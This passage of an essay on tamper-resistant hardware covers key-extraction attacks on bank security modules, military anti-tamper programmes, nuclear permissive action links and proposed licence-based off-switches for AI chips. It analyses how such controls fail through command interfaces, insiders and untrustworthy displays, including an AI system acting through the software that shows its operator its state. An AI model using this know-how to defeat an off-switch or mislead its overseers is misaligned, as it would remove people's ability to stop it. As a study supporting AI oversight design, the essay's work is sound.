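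Reported attack times also differ. The Ritual employee's essay gives about 15 minutes for TEE.fail, while Schneier quotes a press report that calls it a "three-minute attack". The two figures may cover different parts of the attack. Neither includes the months or years of research that came first, or the time an intruder would need to get into the building.

Failures rarely appear in the record. Anderson and several students worked on the 4758 over five years, and nobody has published what that cost. If ten teams each spend $100,000 on a device and one succeeds, the published cost will be at most $100,000, although the teams spent $1 million in total. Teams may also choose targets they expect to break. A list of successful attacks therefore makes hardware look weaker than a list of all attempts would.

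Manufacturers, by contrast, tend to overestimate the cost of an attack. In 1986 a salesman assured Anderson, then working for a bank, that smartcards were secure because the machinery to make them cost $20 million. But an attacker only needed to read a card, not make one. The $170,000 estimate for attacking server memory was too high for a similar reason, because it was based on professional equipment when old second-hand instruments would do.

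Researchers who want attention have reason to emphasize an attack's low price, and companies that use the product have reason to emphasize the laboratory conditions. The most reliable cost figures come with an exact account of what they include. For TEE.fail, "under $1,000 of equipment" is more informative than "cheap" or "impractical".

Governments publish almost nothing about their own attacks. A senior official at an intelligence agency who read a draft of Anderson and Kuhn's 1996 paper told them that nobody could keep a chip's contents from a capable and motivated opponent, and that protection could at most add cost and delay. The official gave no figures and was talking about chips, not sealed modules. Still, the remark suggests that at least one agency was more confident that it could attack chips than the public record justified at the time.

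The rewards companies offer for reporting flaws are a poor substitute for those missing figures. Baker and colleagues found that companies rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws. A state might value the same flaw at many times that amount and would have no reason to report it.

Once researchers have broken a device, the equipment cost they publish is a rough upper limit on what the next attacker must spend on equipment, because that attacker can use the same method or find a cheaper one. The absence of a public break doesn't establish a lower limit. An operator who protects 10,000 chips with a device that has no public break therefore doesn't know F or m, and can't safely assume that either is large.

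## Failures through software, interfaces and people

A hardware security module has to accept commands so that people can use the keys inside it. According to *Tamper Resistance*, attackers can defeat the best modules in banking and government only when people run insecure software on them or control them from insecure devices. Researchers have extracted keys this way from one module with a Level 4 certificate and two with Level 3 certificates. The keys came out through the modules' ordinary connections, so the tamper sensors had nothing to detect.

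### Three modules and their keys

The flaws that Anderson's group at Cambridge found in IBM's 4758 were in the banking program most customers ran on it. This program, the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), checks PINs and exchanges keys so that a bank's computers don't have to handle either in readable form. In 2001 two Cambridge researchers, Richard Clayton and Mike Bond, used the program's own commands to extract the keys.

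The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* lists what the extraction required: about 20 minutes with the module, one employee's permission to combine parts of keys, a standard $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. An insider could do it alone and obtain every key the program protected, including the one a bank uses to calculate its customers' PINs. With that key and a list of account numbers, a thief could make cards that worked in cash machines all over the country.

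The time needed mattered as much as the money, because the thief might be caught at any session with the module. Bond's original plan, which existed only on paper, required three sessions, a week to a month apart. *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* describes how Clayton and Bond reduced this to a single ten-minute session and tried it on a real 4758 in a simulated bank. Their circuit board, which they got free from its maker, tested keys about 20 times as fast as an ordinary PC. None of these figures includes the researchers' labour.

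Clayton and Bond also explain why a thief might prefer the module to the bank's mainframe. Almost every action in a bank leaves a record, but banks kept poor records of the commands they sent to their modules. The output was encrypted, so the audits' designers may not have realized it could be valuable.

IBM released a repaired version in February 2002. The person who checked a finished key could no longer change it, and Clayton and Bond confirm that their attack stopped working. It also let customers turn the repairs off, in case they wanted the upgrade for other reasons.

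The Luna CA3 was a removable card that organizations issuing digital certificates used to hold their private keys. Its owner could lock it in a safe, and it had a Level 3 certificate. In *Unwrapping the Chrysalis*, Bond, Cvrček and Murdoch (2004) estimate that their attack took seven months, including less than a day of physical work. They opened a card that had already failed, found to their surprise that it contained no potting, and used it to study the software. They could then extract keys from a working card by sending it commands. Their equipment included a commercial program for analysing software, a logic analyser (an instrument that records digital signals) and an adapter that cost about $100.

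This attack needed authorization from the security officer in charge of the card, so a stranger could not have used it. *Tamper Resistance* calls the crucial step "unauthenticated", which makes the flaw sound worse than it was. Bond and colleagues present their result as a way for owners to move their keys to another manufacturer's device, which the card's maker didn't let them do. A dishonest security officer could presumably have used it too. Their report mentions no repair. Their Czech article *Bezpečný hardware, který není zase tak bezpečný* (2004) questions the value of the card's Level 3 evaluation.

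The most serious of the three attacks needed no insider. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune, of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, found 14 flaws in a module from a major manufacturer. Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) explains that someone who had taken over the server containing the module could extract every key without a password. A memo from the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019), identifies the module as a SafeNet ProtectServer made by Gemalto, with a Level 3 certificate.

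Gemalto fixed the flaws with new firmware. But an attacker who compromised the module before the update could leave a backdoor that the update didn't remove, and could make the module generate predictable keys. So even a customer who updated promptly couldn't be certain that the module was clean. Ledger doesn't say how much the work cost or how long it took, but it does say that outsiders seldom test such modules because they are expensive and kept in secure places.

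### Why commands are hard to secure

The 4758's program correctly implemented a flawed specification, while Gemalto's module had programming errors in the code that handled commands. But both devices had to process whatever the server sent them, and some of what it could send was harmful.

Anderson and colleagues point out that if a module performs any cryptographic operation on request, whoever takes over the server can use the keys freely without ever learning them. Designers can instead offer only commands tailored to the job, such as checking a PIN, but each command then has to use a secret safely even when an opponent chooses the rest of the input. The researchers knew of no general way to design such commands.

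The first problem would be especially serious for an off-switch that stops a system unless the system has signed permission to keep running. Anyone who could get the module to sign a permission wouldn't need to steal the key.

Testing commands one at a time isn't enough either. In 2000 Anderson asked how anyone could be sure that no chain of 17 commands would reveal a key. If a module accepts 100 different commands, there are a million sequences of three and 10³⁴ sequences of 17, before counting the different data each command can carry.

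Manufacturers also tend to add commands over time. The designer of the Visa Security Module, one of the first bank modules, told Anderson and colleagues that it had been secure when he sold it to Visa, and blamed its weaknesses on commands that others had added since. Some of those weaknesses went unnoticed for more than a decade.

In another case, a bank wanted to renumber its accounts without sending customers new PINs, so it commissioned a special command for the conversion. The designers warned that the command was dangerous and that the bank should remove it afterwards, but the bank forgot. A year or so later, a programmer noticed a way to use it to work out customers' PINs.

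Old commands remain because other equipment depends on them. *Tamper Resistance* attributes most of the flaws in the 4758's banking program to compatibility with earlier devices, and adds that most other modules were worse. Visa also required new operations from time to time, which could introduce the same weakness into every manufacturer's modules at once. Repairing one command may leave the same mistake in another. Clayton and Bond found a second instance of a known flaw only because they carried out the attack instead of only describing it.

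Old code slowed the attack on the Luna card. Bond and colleagues spent about a third of their time on the cloning software dealing with obsolete functions and needless complications. The obsolete functions were the hardest part to understand because they had once been genuine and still looked plausible. An evaluator looking for flaws would have had the same difficulty.

### Flaws reported in 2025 and 2026

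Banks still use later versions of the program that Clayton and Bond attacked. In February 2026, IBM's *Security Bulletin* disclosed a flaw in the versions for the 4769 and 4770, both of which had earned Level 4 certificates. The flaw could let someone without a login run commands with high privileges. IBM rated its severity at 9.8 out of 10, offered no workaround and urged customers to install new firmware. A week later, *Critical Vulnerability in IBM Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA)* (2026), from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, reported no confirmed attacks using the flaw.

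INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59693* (2025), an entry in a Spanish database of security flaws, gives a weakness in three of Entrust's nShield products the same score as the IBM flaw. Someone at the machine could open its outer case without leaving evidence and gain privileged access to the board that manages it. IBM's rating is for an attack over a network, so the two flaws call for very different precautions.

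The nShield case is also some evidence for putting one protected device inside another. Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025) describes how testers got into the outer appliance through a port on its front panel. The company says they did not reach the HSM card inside or its keys. Entrust has issued an update and knows of no attacks on customers. Still, someone who controls the appliance may be able to send requests to the card, which is the situation Anderson and colleagues warned about.

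A module can also fail without an attacker. In October 2026, eight root certificates from eMudhra, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, turned out to have private keys that were easy to guess. OpenNET's *Проблемные корневые сертификаты eMudhra были сгенерированы в HSM и прошли независимый аудит* (2026) reports that each key contained one byte of randomness instead of 48, leaving only 256 possibilities. Anyone with such a key could impersonate any website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked private keys for eight CA certificates*.

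eMudhra says it created the keys at a public ceremony in April 2025, using modules with Level 3 certificates, and that the certificates passed an independent audit. A fault while the modules were encrypting and decrypting keys produced a second, weak set, which ended up in the certificates. The company was still looking for the cause in late October. Nobody had noticed the fault because the private keys never left the modules in readable form. The secrecy that protects a good key from thieves had also hidden bad ones from the auditors.

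### Managers, engineers and guards

In early bank modules, the master key came on a removable memory chip or as a string of numbers that somebody typed in. An employee could pocket the chip or copy down the numbers. Banks responded with *shared control*, splitting the key into two or three parts and keeping each in a different department's safe, so that nobody could learn the whole key without help from the other departments.

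This depended on senior staff doing a tedious job themselves. The manual might tell the custodians to erase a module's keys before an engineer repaired it and reload them afterwards. Anderson writes that managers often gave both key parts to the engineer to save trouble. Many senior men regarded typing as women's work, and few people read the manual. One dishonest engineer had the managers enter their parts on a laptop that recorded them. Anderson also found branches that kept the paper master keys for a cash machine in the correspondence file, where any staff member could look them up.

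Suppose a key is split among three custodians, each with an independent 1% chance of being dishonest. The chance that all three are dishonest is one in a million. If they hand their parts to one engineer who also has a 1% chance of being dishonest, the chance that a dishonest person has the whole key rises to one in a hundred.

Even when everyone follows the rules, shared control may protect one property and not another. Clayton and Bond point out that in the 4758's banking program, three officers had to collude to learn a key, but any one of them could change it. If each officer has the same 1% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one of the three is dishonest is about 3%, and adding a fourth officer would increase it. IBM's 2002 repair dealt with this by separating the job of checking a key from that of entering it.

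An off-switch that needs three people's approval would have a similar weakness. It would be harder to trigger maliciously, but any one of the three could prevent a stop by refusing or being away.

An engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next without the managers' help, and an impostor might have been able to do the same. According to a University of Cambridge history of these devices, anyone who looked like a maintenance engineer and could get the right instrument near a potted module had a reasonable chance of obtaining its keys.

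Anderson assumes that an engineer was in effect alone with the module, because the guards who escorted engineers couldn't judge the work. A specialist working on an off-switch would also be in effect unsupervised, unless the observer understood the equipment well enough to object.

### How far the remedies worked

Engineers lost their excuse for opening the sealed core once the serviceable parts were moved outside it, though the core still needed a membrane to protect it from anyone left alone with it. Separating the commands has been harder. Some modules now have an internal set that the manufacturer tries to keep clean and an external set that meets the standards of banking or another industry. The software between the two has to anticipate and block every harmful request. According to *Tamper Resistance*, many banks buy expensive secure modules to comply with rules, then rely on other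 controls to keep attackers away from them. Specialist companies sell firewalls to protect the modules from malicious commands.

A device with a simple job can work with far fewer commands. Reducing a set from 100 to 10 cuts the number of three-command sequences from a million to a thousand, few enough to examine. For example, Anderson and colleagues describe the machines that sell prepaid electricity. A module inside each machine holds the keys to the local meters and a counter that limits how much electricity the machine can sell. When the credit runs out, the machine stops until it receives an encrypted message from a higher-level device, which the electricity distributor typically authorizes after being paid. Tampering with the counter should erase the keys.

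This is a dead man's switch that ordinary shops have used for years. Someone who steals the machine can sell only the credit that remains, even if the switch doesn't detect the theft or receive an order to stop. Its designers could keep it simple because it had to limit only one quantity. A switch that had to determine whether a computer was being used safely would need much more outside information, and each source would be another interface to protect.

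Level 4 required formal verification, a kind of mathematical proof, for the 4758's software, and this worked well within its limits. In *Trusting Trusted Hardware*, Smith and Austel (1998) planned to verify the bootstrap software, which starts the module and controls who may load other programs. They assumed that the physical tamper response worked, and the proof did not cover the banking program. *Tamper Resistance* describes the 4758's operating system as formally verified, but Smith and Austel treated it as possibly faulty or even malicious.

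A software error could defeat a tamper response that works by erasing secure memory. If a bug let a hostile program copy the memory's contents, the copy would survive any later erasure. An alarm is therefore certain to destroy only what is in that memory at the time.

Since the late 1980s, researchers have also written programs that search for harmful sequences of commands. A search that finds nothing gives some assurance, but in 2005 Anderson and colleagues still considered such analysis to be at a very early stage. They expected commands to remain the weak spot of most high-end systems, and the flaws of 2019 and 2026 are consistent with that.

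### What the operator sees

Even a module with perfect software may depend on an untrustworthy screen. None of the devices Anderson surveys has a really trustworthy user interface. Some bank modules have a physical lock on the front, so only someone with the metal key can perform privileged operations. But the keyholder still relies on an ordinary PC to show what the module is about to sign. The PC could display a payment for a book while sending the module an order to remortgage the owner's house.

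A secure module can leave its owner worse off in such a case. Someone who uses a legally recognized signature device may be liable for everything signed with its key, so the device's reputation for security would count against a victim who denied approving the mortgage.

Some makers of cryptocurrency wallets have tried to solve this by adding a screen to the device. In several products, a secure chip holds the keys while a less secure one controls the screen. Saleem Rashid described how someone with brief access to the device, such as a hotel maid, could replace the software on the less secure chip. The secure chip could not detect the change, and the owner would keep trusting the screen.

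The operator of an off-switch would have to rely on what a screen shows about a system when deciding whether to stop it. This reliance is a particular concern if the system can act through the software that produces the display.

Anderson concludes that security processors are typically vulnerable at their interfaces, whether with people, sensors or other systems. A module's enclosure therefore protects a key only as well as the weakest interface the module has to trust. A module needs some interfaces to be useful, but a designer can strengthen the protection by making it accept fewer commands and rely on fewer people and machines.

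## Tamper protection and use control in weapons

A bank keeps its hardware security module in a building it controls, but an air force sells missiles to other countries and loses aircraft over enemy territory. Whoever ends up with that equipment can study it in a laboratory for years without a guard noticing.

The US military runs an *anti-tamper* programme for ordinary weapons, meant to keep foreign engineers from learning how they work. For nuclear weapons it also has *use control*, measures that let authorized people use a weapon and stop everyone else. Use control is closer to an off-switch, but more public evidence exists on the cost of adding anti-tamper protection to a complicated machine.

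### Making captured weapons harder to copy

In the 1950s the American AIM-9 air-to-air missile performed far better than its designers had expected. The Soviet Union obtained the technology and quickly produced a copy, which NATO called the Atoll. Huber and Scott (1999), in *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition*, use the case to show what a weapons programme can lose when an adversary obtains its technology. They thought the risk was growing because the United States was selling more of its latest equipment to allies and sending its own forces abroad more often.

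In February 1999 the Department of Defense (now the Department of War) told each military service to protect the critical technologies in its weapons. A technology is critical if losing it would make the weapon less effective, shorten its useful life or force a major change in the programme. In 2001 the department made the Air Force its Executive Agent for anti-tamper, responsible for carrying out the policy across all the services.

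According to *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, the programme's techniques should delay or discourage reverse engineering (taking a device apart to learn how it works) but won't prevent a foreign power from exploiting a captured weapon. The current policy, the Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), aims to deter, impede, detect and respond to attempts at reverse engineering.

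A delay can be enough because military technology goes out of date. Huber and Scott say that a specialized chip may not be worth much protection if commercial products will match it in three to five years. They also say that spending $10 million to gain five years looks like poor value if the whole development budget is $50 million, but the same sum might buy ten years for a larger programme. For an off-switch, a delay helps only if somebody uses the time to stop the system in another way.

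Officials describe the techniques only in general terms. Some programmes encrypt their software, and some coat chips with an opaque layer that is hard to remove without wrecking the chip. Others use parts that destroy themselves. Huber and Scott point out that such parts make repairs difficult, since a technician can't lift a lid if doing so sets off an explosive. Changing the batteries in early bank modules caused a milder version of this problem.

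### Deciding what to protect

A programme manager has to decide which parts of a weapon are critical before protecting them. GAO's auditors collected information from 17 programmes in 2003 and studied six of them in depth. They found that people could disagree widely about the same weapon. One manager listed 400 critical technologies, which an intelligence agency cut to about 50. Another treated an entire system as a single critical technology, and the agency divided it into about 15.

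An intelligence official told GAO that two services had used the same critical technology but only one had protected it. A foreign laboratory could have learned the secret from the unprotected weapon, which would have made the other service's protection useless. Both services eventually protected the technology, but the Executive Agent had two full-time staff and no office could see what every programme had decided, so the same thing could happen again.

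Managers also had a reason to find no critical technologies in their systems, because protecting them would take money from their own budgets and time from their own schedules. Two managers said they had none, until a committee that reviews exports of stealth technology told them to reconsider.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), a follow-up report based on interviews with 14 programme offices, found that the Executive Agent by then had four staff, a website and an online course. The services still disagreed about what to protect. The Army counted only state-of-the-art technology as critical information, while the Navy used that term for software and a different one for hardware. One Air Force programme had spent two years drawing up its list of what to protect.

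The Navy was building a database of what each programme had identified. The Air Force hadn't agreed to contribute, and the Missile Defense Agency couldn't, because its information was too highly classified for the database. The agency had developed a model for deciding how much protection a technology needed, but the Executive Agent and the services found it too long and complex to use.

Managers then needed to know how capable their opponents were, but some received contradictory intelligence assessments, typically about whether a particular country could reverse-engineer the equipment. Four of the five programmes that had reached the stage of choosing protection had trouble working out how much was enough. Managers had no tool for comparing the strength of different solutions, whereas a bank can at least ask for a FIPS 140 level, despite the standard's limits.

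### What protection cost

Most of the programmes that GAO visited in 2003 had seen costs rise or expected them to. These are the cases it reported:

| Programme | Cost of anti-tamper protection | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade with a new receiver | An estimated $31 million, or 10% of total unit cost | Officials feared that the main buyer would order fewer |
| Programme without enough money | An estimated $56 million, or 10% of the budget | Work on protection waited for separate funding |
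| Programme that changed an existing contract | $12.5 million, plus perhaps $3,372 per unit later | Contributed to a six-month delay |
| System that might be exported | An estimated $87 million for two technologies, about half of it for testing | Might take five years |
| International programme | Contractor still working out the cost | 60 days' delay so far |

The contractor in the third case had first asked for $35 million, but the programme office rejected some of the proposed techniques. The 10% figures come from only two programmes, and the department had no systematic data on costs, so these figures may not be typical. They do show that protection can cost enough to affect how many weapons a service buys.

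Adding tamper protection late made matters worse. On one programme, the team responsible for a protective coating didn't coordinate with the teams designing the rest of the system, and nobody discovered until just before production that the coating caused malfunctions. The programme office obtained a temporary waiver to test the weapon without the coating.

Another programme tried a general-purpose coating, which also made the system malfunction. It asked a national laboratory for help, but the laboratory's solution melted key components. The contractor then developed a new coating and other protections that worked. A third programme needed a technique for miniaturized parts. Researchers had expected to finish the technique in 2002, but by the time of the audit they estimated 2006. In the meantime, US personnel were to guard the equipment abroad and keep it in a locked room, which officials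 considered less reliable than the technique.

All three cases suggest that designers can't safely treat tamper protection as a separate layer. A coating affects heat and electrical behaviour, and a self-destructing part affects maintenance. Adding an off-switch to a finished AI accelerator would pose the same risk, and would be harder still if its designers had already sold thousands of unprotected chips.

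### The policy since 2008

GAO asked the department in 2008 to issue a formal instruction, because managers could ignore a broad memorandum. The department disagreed, saying it was already revising a related policy. GAO later marked the recommendation as implemented, although the promised manual was still unfinished and was expected in October 2013. In September 2015, the department replaced the original memorandum, by then more than 16 years old, with a directive devoted to anti-tamper.

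The directive addresses several of the auditors' complaints. Each service must have its protections evaluated by people independent of the weapons programme. The Air Force must compare plans across the department so that one service doesn't expose what another protects. It must also confirm that a weapon meets the requirements before it is exported. The U.S. Air Force's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agency* (2019), a budget document, adds that every programme with critical information needs a validated anti-tamper plan.

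The Department of War's *DoW Issuances* still lists the directive as current policy. The directive's latest change, in December 2020, only moved responsibility for it to another office. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 may affect how the policy works in practice. The act requires a framework for improving the rules on transferring technology to foreign buyers, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary*.

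Spending has grown much more than the written policy has changed. The Executive Agent had about $8 million a year in 2004. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) shows $65.4 million for the programme in fiscal year 2025, $62.8 million in 2026 and a request for $130.6 million in 2027. It doesn't explain why the request doubled. These sums pay for research, evaluation and administration, while the weapons programmes pay most of the cost of installing protection.

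GAO's 2008 report seems to be the latest public audit devoted to anti-tamper, though a newer one could exist in secret. In December 2025, for example, the DoD Office of Inspector General announced its *Evaluation of a Classified program FY 24-1* (2025), but the subject is secret and there is no public version, even a redacted one.

Public scrutiny of weapons testing in general has also become less reliable. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports from another GAO audit that the Pentagon's operational testing office was overseeing 173 weapons in May 2025 and then dropped 90 of them, though some of those programmes had ended or merged. Officials told the auditors that staff cuts made weapons more likely to reach the forces with undocumented shortcomings. The audit wasn't about anti-tamper, which has its own evaluators.

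### What secrecy hides

None of these documents shows how often the protection works. GAO said in 2008 that it had not evaluated whether programmes had enough protection. The Air Force classifies the detailed breakdown of the programme's spending, and US policy is to acknowledge that weapons contain anti-tamper techniques without describing them.

Huber and Scott defend this policy by arguing that many techniques are "fragile", meaning that they are much easier to defeat once someone knows which one protects a weapon. They also write that no anti-tamper technique is foolproof and recommend using several layers. Their argument for secrecy is reasonable, but secrecy also prevents outside researchers from looking for mistakes the way Anderson's group did with bank modules.

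The lack of reported failures is only weak evidence that the protection holds. A country that had reverse-engineered an American missile would want to keep that secret, and so would the United States if it found out. Suppose there is an even chance that a foreign laboratory has defeated a particular protection, and a 5% chance that the public would hear about a defeat. Hearing nothing then lowers the probability of a defeat only from 50% to about 49%. If researchers were free to attack the device and publish, and the public had an 80% chance of hearing about a success, hearing nothing would lower it to about 17%.

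For at least the programme's first nine years, the department had no consistent way of deciding what to protect or how strongly, so the quality of the protection probably varied a great deal from one weapon to another. The audits do not show that the protection fails, however. They describe problems with management, cost and installation, and a badly run programme can still produce a few excellent devices.

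### When the crew has to destroy the equipment

Without an automatic tamper response, people have to destroy sensitive equipment themselves. On 23 January 1968, the crew of the USS Pueblo, a US Navy signals intelligence ship, tried to destroy the ship's secret documents and machines before North Korea captured it.

The crew destroyed very little of the classified material on board. The ship carried 539 classified documents and pieces of equipment, and one NSA assessment found that up to 80% had been compromised, according to Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025). Only 5% of the electronic equipment was beyond repair or use. The crew properly destroyed just one of the ship's two KW-7 cipher machines, removing its circuit boards and chipping the components to pieces, according to Crypto Museum.

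One reason was a lack of tools. The Black Vault's *USS Pueblo Incident*, an introduction to an archive of declassified documents, says the crew could not destroy everything because the ship had no shredders or effective destruction devices. Another reason was the amount of material. At two minutes per item, destroying all 539 items would take one person 18 hours, or ten people nearly two hours if they all had hammers and knew where everything was.

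The crew had not practised the destruction, either. The NSA's experts called it "highly disorganized" and blamed Lieutenant Steve Harris for not drilling the men. Crypto Museum says the crew did its best. These accounts could both be true, because an unrehearsed crew can work hard and still do the job badly.

Leaving unnecessary equipment and keys ashore would have prevented some of the Pueblo's losses, and would have protected that material better than any device for destroying it. The NSA found that the ship was carrying four KG-14 cipher devices that it didn't need and had no keys to operate. It also had old keys from November and December, and unused keys for February and March.

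The United States didn't know for months how much it had lost, because North Korea held the crew until December 1968 and nobody could ask them what they had destroyed. In an early assessment, the NSA wrote that without better information it had to describe the damage in "foreboding tones". In May it gave intelligence chiefs a worst-case estimate, and it completed a final assessment only after interviewing the crew. If the owner of an automatic erasure system can't confirm that it worked, they likewise have to assume that the secrets were compromised, even if the erasure succeeded.

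After the loss of the cipher machines, the Pentagon asked in February 1969 whether the NSA would speed up its research on secure communications. Howard Barlow, who ran that work, replied that the agency already expected opponents to capture tactical equipment now and then. The NSA relied on changing the keys every day, so it saw no need for an emergency replacement of the machines.

This works only if the keys stay secret. Around the time of the capture, John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, began selling key lists to the Soviet Union, and he continued for more than 15 years. The approach also doesn't help missile designers, who can't change a missile's design every day. Anti-tamper protection has to guard the design itself, which is why its managers worry much more about secrecy.

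The US Navy had a similar experience on 1 April 2001, when one of its EP-3E surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. The crew broke equipment with an axe and threw some material into the sea before landing. A review by the Navy and the NSA later that year found that the destruction was incomplete and that the crew lacked adequate training for it. After 33 years, the Navy still relied on crews to improvise the destruction while also trying to save their own lives.

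Zeroization avoids some of these problems because it destroys only a small key, whereas the crews had to smash whole machines. But someone still has to decide in advance which secrets need protection, keep unnecessary copies off the ship, and test that the mechanism works.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons need protection against unauthorized use as well as copying. Around 1960, an American inspection team visiting NATO bases found aircraft ready to take off with foreign pilots in the cockpit and US nuclear weapons on board. The only visible sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. When the sentry at a German airfield said he would shoot the pilot if the aircraft tried to leave without permission, Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

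The technical answer was the *permissive action link (PAL)*. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear matters, defines this as a device in or attached to a weapon system that prevents arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. Stealing the weapon is therefore not enough to use it. The handbook describes several other forms of use control:

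| Measure | What sets it off | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | Entry of the correct code | Allows arming or launch, which the device otherwise prevents |
| System coded control | A code sent from outside, after the president authorizes use | Allows a missile, submarine or bomber crew to use its weapons |
| Command disablement | A person's decision | Makes the warhead inoperable without violence |
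| Active protection | An attempt to reach critical components | Automatically damages or destroys them |

Command disablement is an ordinary off-switch, because somebody decides to use it. Active protection is a tamper response, like the one in a bank's module. The military doesn't install either on every weapon, and the handbook doesn't say which weapons have them.

According to published accounts, some later PALs would also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock, leaving it inoperable until the factory rebuilt it. A 1987 account reported a belief that even a national laboratory with the weapon and its drawings couldn't set it off without the code, but no public test supports that claim. An official description from a decade earlier said only that the devices reduced the probability of an unauthorized detonation.

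The armed forces resisted PALs for years. They came to accept them partly because locks gave them more freedom to spread weapons out in a crisis, making the weapons harder to destroy, without losing control of them. Installation was still slow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey had no PALs, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without President Kennedy's permission.

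In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, the US defence secretary learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no permissive action links (PALs). Installing the rest took another two years. In 1981, about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks, almost 20 years after engineers developed the first electronic ones.

### Always and never

People who work with nuclear weapons refer to the "always/never rule". A weapon must always work when the president has authorized its use, and it must never detonate otherwise. The requirements conflict because almost any safeguard against unauthorized use adds a way for authorized use to fail. The operator may not receive the code or may enter it incorrectly, or the lock may jam.

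Suppose a lock has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving way to an unauthorized attempt and a 1 in 100 chance of failing to open after a valid order. If the failures are independent, adding a second lock has these effects:

| Arrangement | Unauthorized attempt succeeds | Valid order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One lock | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Two locks, and both must open | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 50 |
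| Two locks, and either is enough | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |

Rearranging the locks improves one column and makes the other worse. To improve both, the designer needs a better lock.

For decades, the Navy's weapons had no PALs while at sea. Submarines are hard to capture and carry no foreign crew, so the risk of unauthorized use seemed small. They are also hard to reach by radio, so a code might not arrive. The Navy instead relied on procedures that required much of the crew to cooperate. It later accepted an outside code as well, and according to the handbook, a submarine crew now needs one to launch its ballistic missiles.

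A commander who cares mostly that weapons always work when ordered can also defeat a lock without touching its hardware. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the Air Force had set the unlock code for missiles in American silos to eight zeros. The Air Force denies it. If Blair was right, the locks worked, but the people in charge of them had chosen a code anyone could guess.

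The Department of Defense handles part of the conflict by ranking safety above reliability in accidents. In normal conditions, including rough handling and the stress of a launch, the weapon has to stay both safe and reliable. In a plane crash or a fire, it must still not detonate, but it no longer has to work afterwards. Designers can therefore let an accident ruin the weapon, which is a form of fail-secure design.

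According to the handbook, the "never" requirement means that the probability of a nuclear detonation before a weapon receives the proper signals must be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in any credible accident. Engineers could not establish the first figure by testing alone, because to be 95% confident of it they would need to observe about three billion weapon lifetimes without a detonation. They have to rely on analysing the design and testing its parts.

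Both figures are for accidental detonations, such as those caused by a lightning strike or a fault. The handbook gives no probability for someone deliberately defeating the use controls. Leaving it out is probably wise, since it would depend on who the attacker was and how long they had.

The military protects a weapon with guards as well as a lock. Security forces aim to detect an intruder as far from the weapon as possible and delay them until more guards arrive. If that fails, the guards have to take back control of the weapon immediately. If they can do that in 20 minutes, a lock that holds for an hour may be enough. A missile lying in enemy territory has no guards, so its protection would have to last for years to be equally useful.

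At least two people must be present whenever someone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon, and each must understand the task well enough to spot a mistake or an unauthorized act. The guards who escorted engineers to bank modules lacked that knowledge. The Department of Defense also tests its defences with exercises in which one force attacks and another defends, while the crew of the Pueblo had no comparable practice.

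A PAL differs from most off-switches because the nuclear weapon it locks is almost never used, so on an ordinary day nobody notices if the lock fails to open. An AI system is useful only while it's running. If it depended on a similar lock, as in proposals for AI chips that need permission to operate, it would interrupt somebody's work every time it wrongly stayed locked, and its operators would have a daily reason to weaken the lock.

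## Off-switches proposed for AI chips

Several proposed off-switches for AI chips work much like a permissive action link: the chip stays locked unless an authorized person keeps unlocking it. The designs differ mainly in how deep in the hardware the lock sits. A firmware lock could be ready soonest, but one built into the silicon would be much harder to remove.

### Licences in firmware

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed that advanced chips should need an operating licence, but it left most of the engineering open. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a version that a manufacturer could install through a firmware update. The licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor.

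The chip checks the signature and records the serial number, so nobody can use the same licence twice. It then counts down the cycles as it works, and when the count reaches zero, it halts and checks for another licence. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last nearly six days at an assumed 2 billion cycles a second.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to a commercial precedent at Intel, which already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips. Petrie thought the firmware version could reach AI chips within a year, including chips already sold, and that Nvidia's H100 seemed to have the security features that version needed.

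The design can be introduced quickly because it relies on whatever protection the chip already has, but Petrie accepted that physical attacks could defeat it. An owner could also stockpile licences and keep using them after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie saw the firmware as a stopgap until a hardware version arrived two to four years later.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

In 2025 Petrie described such a hardware version. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI accelerator. Each block controls a minor but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and follows these steps:

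1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its part of the chip doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the authorizer, which might be a regulator or a group of countries.
3. If the authorizer approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
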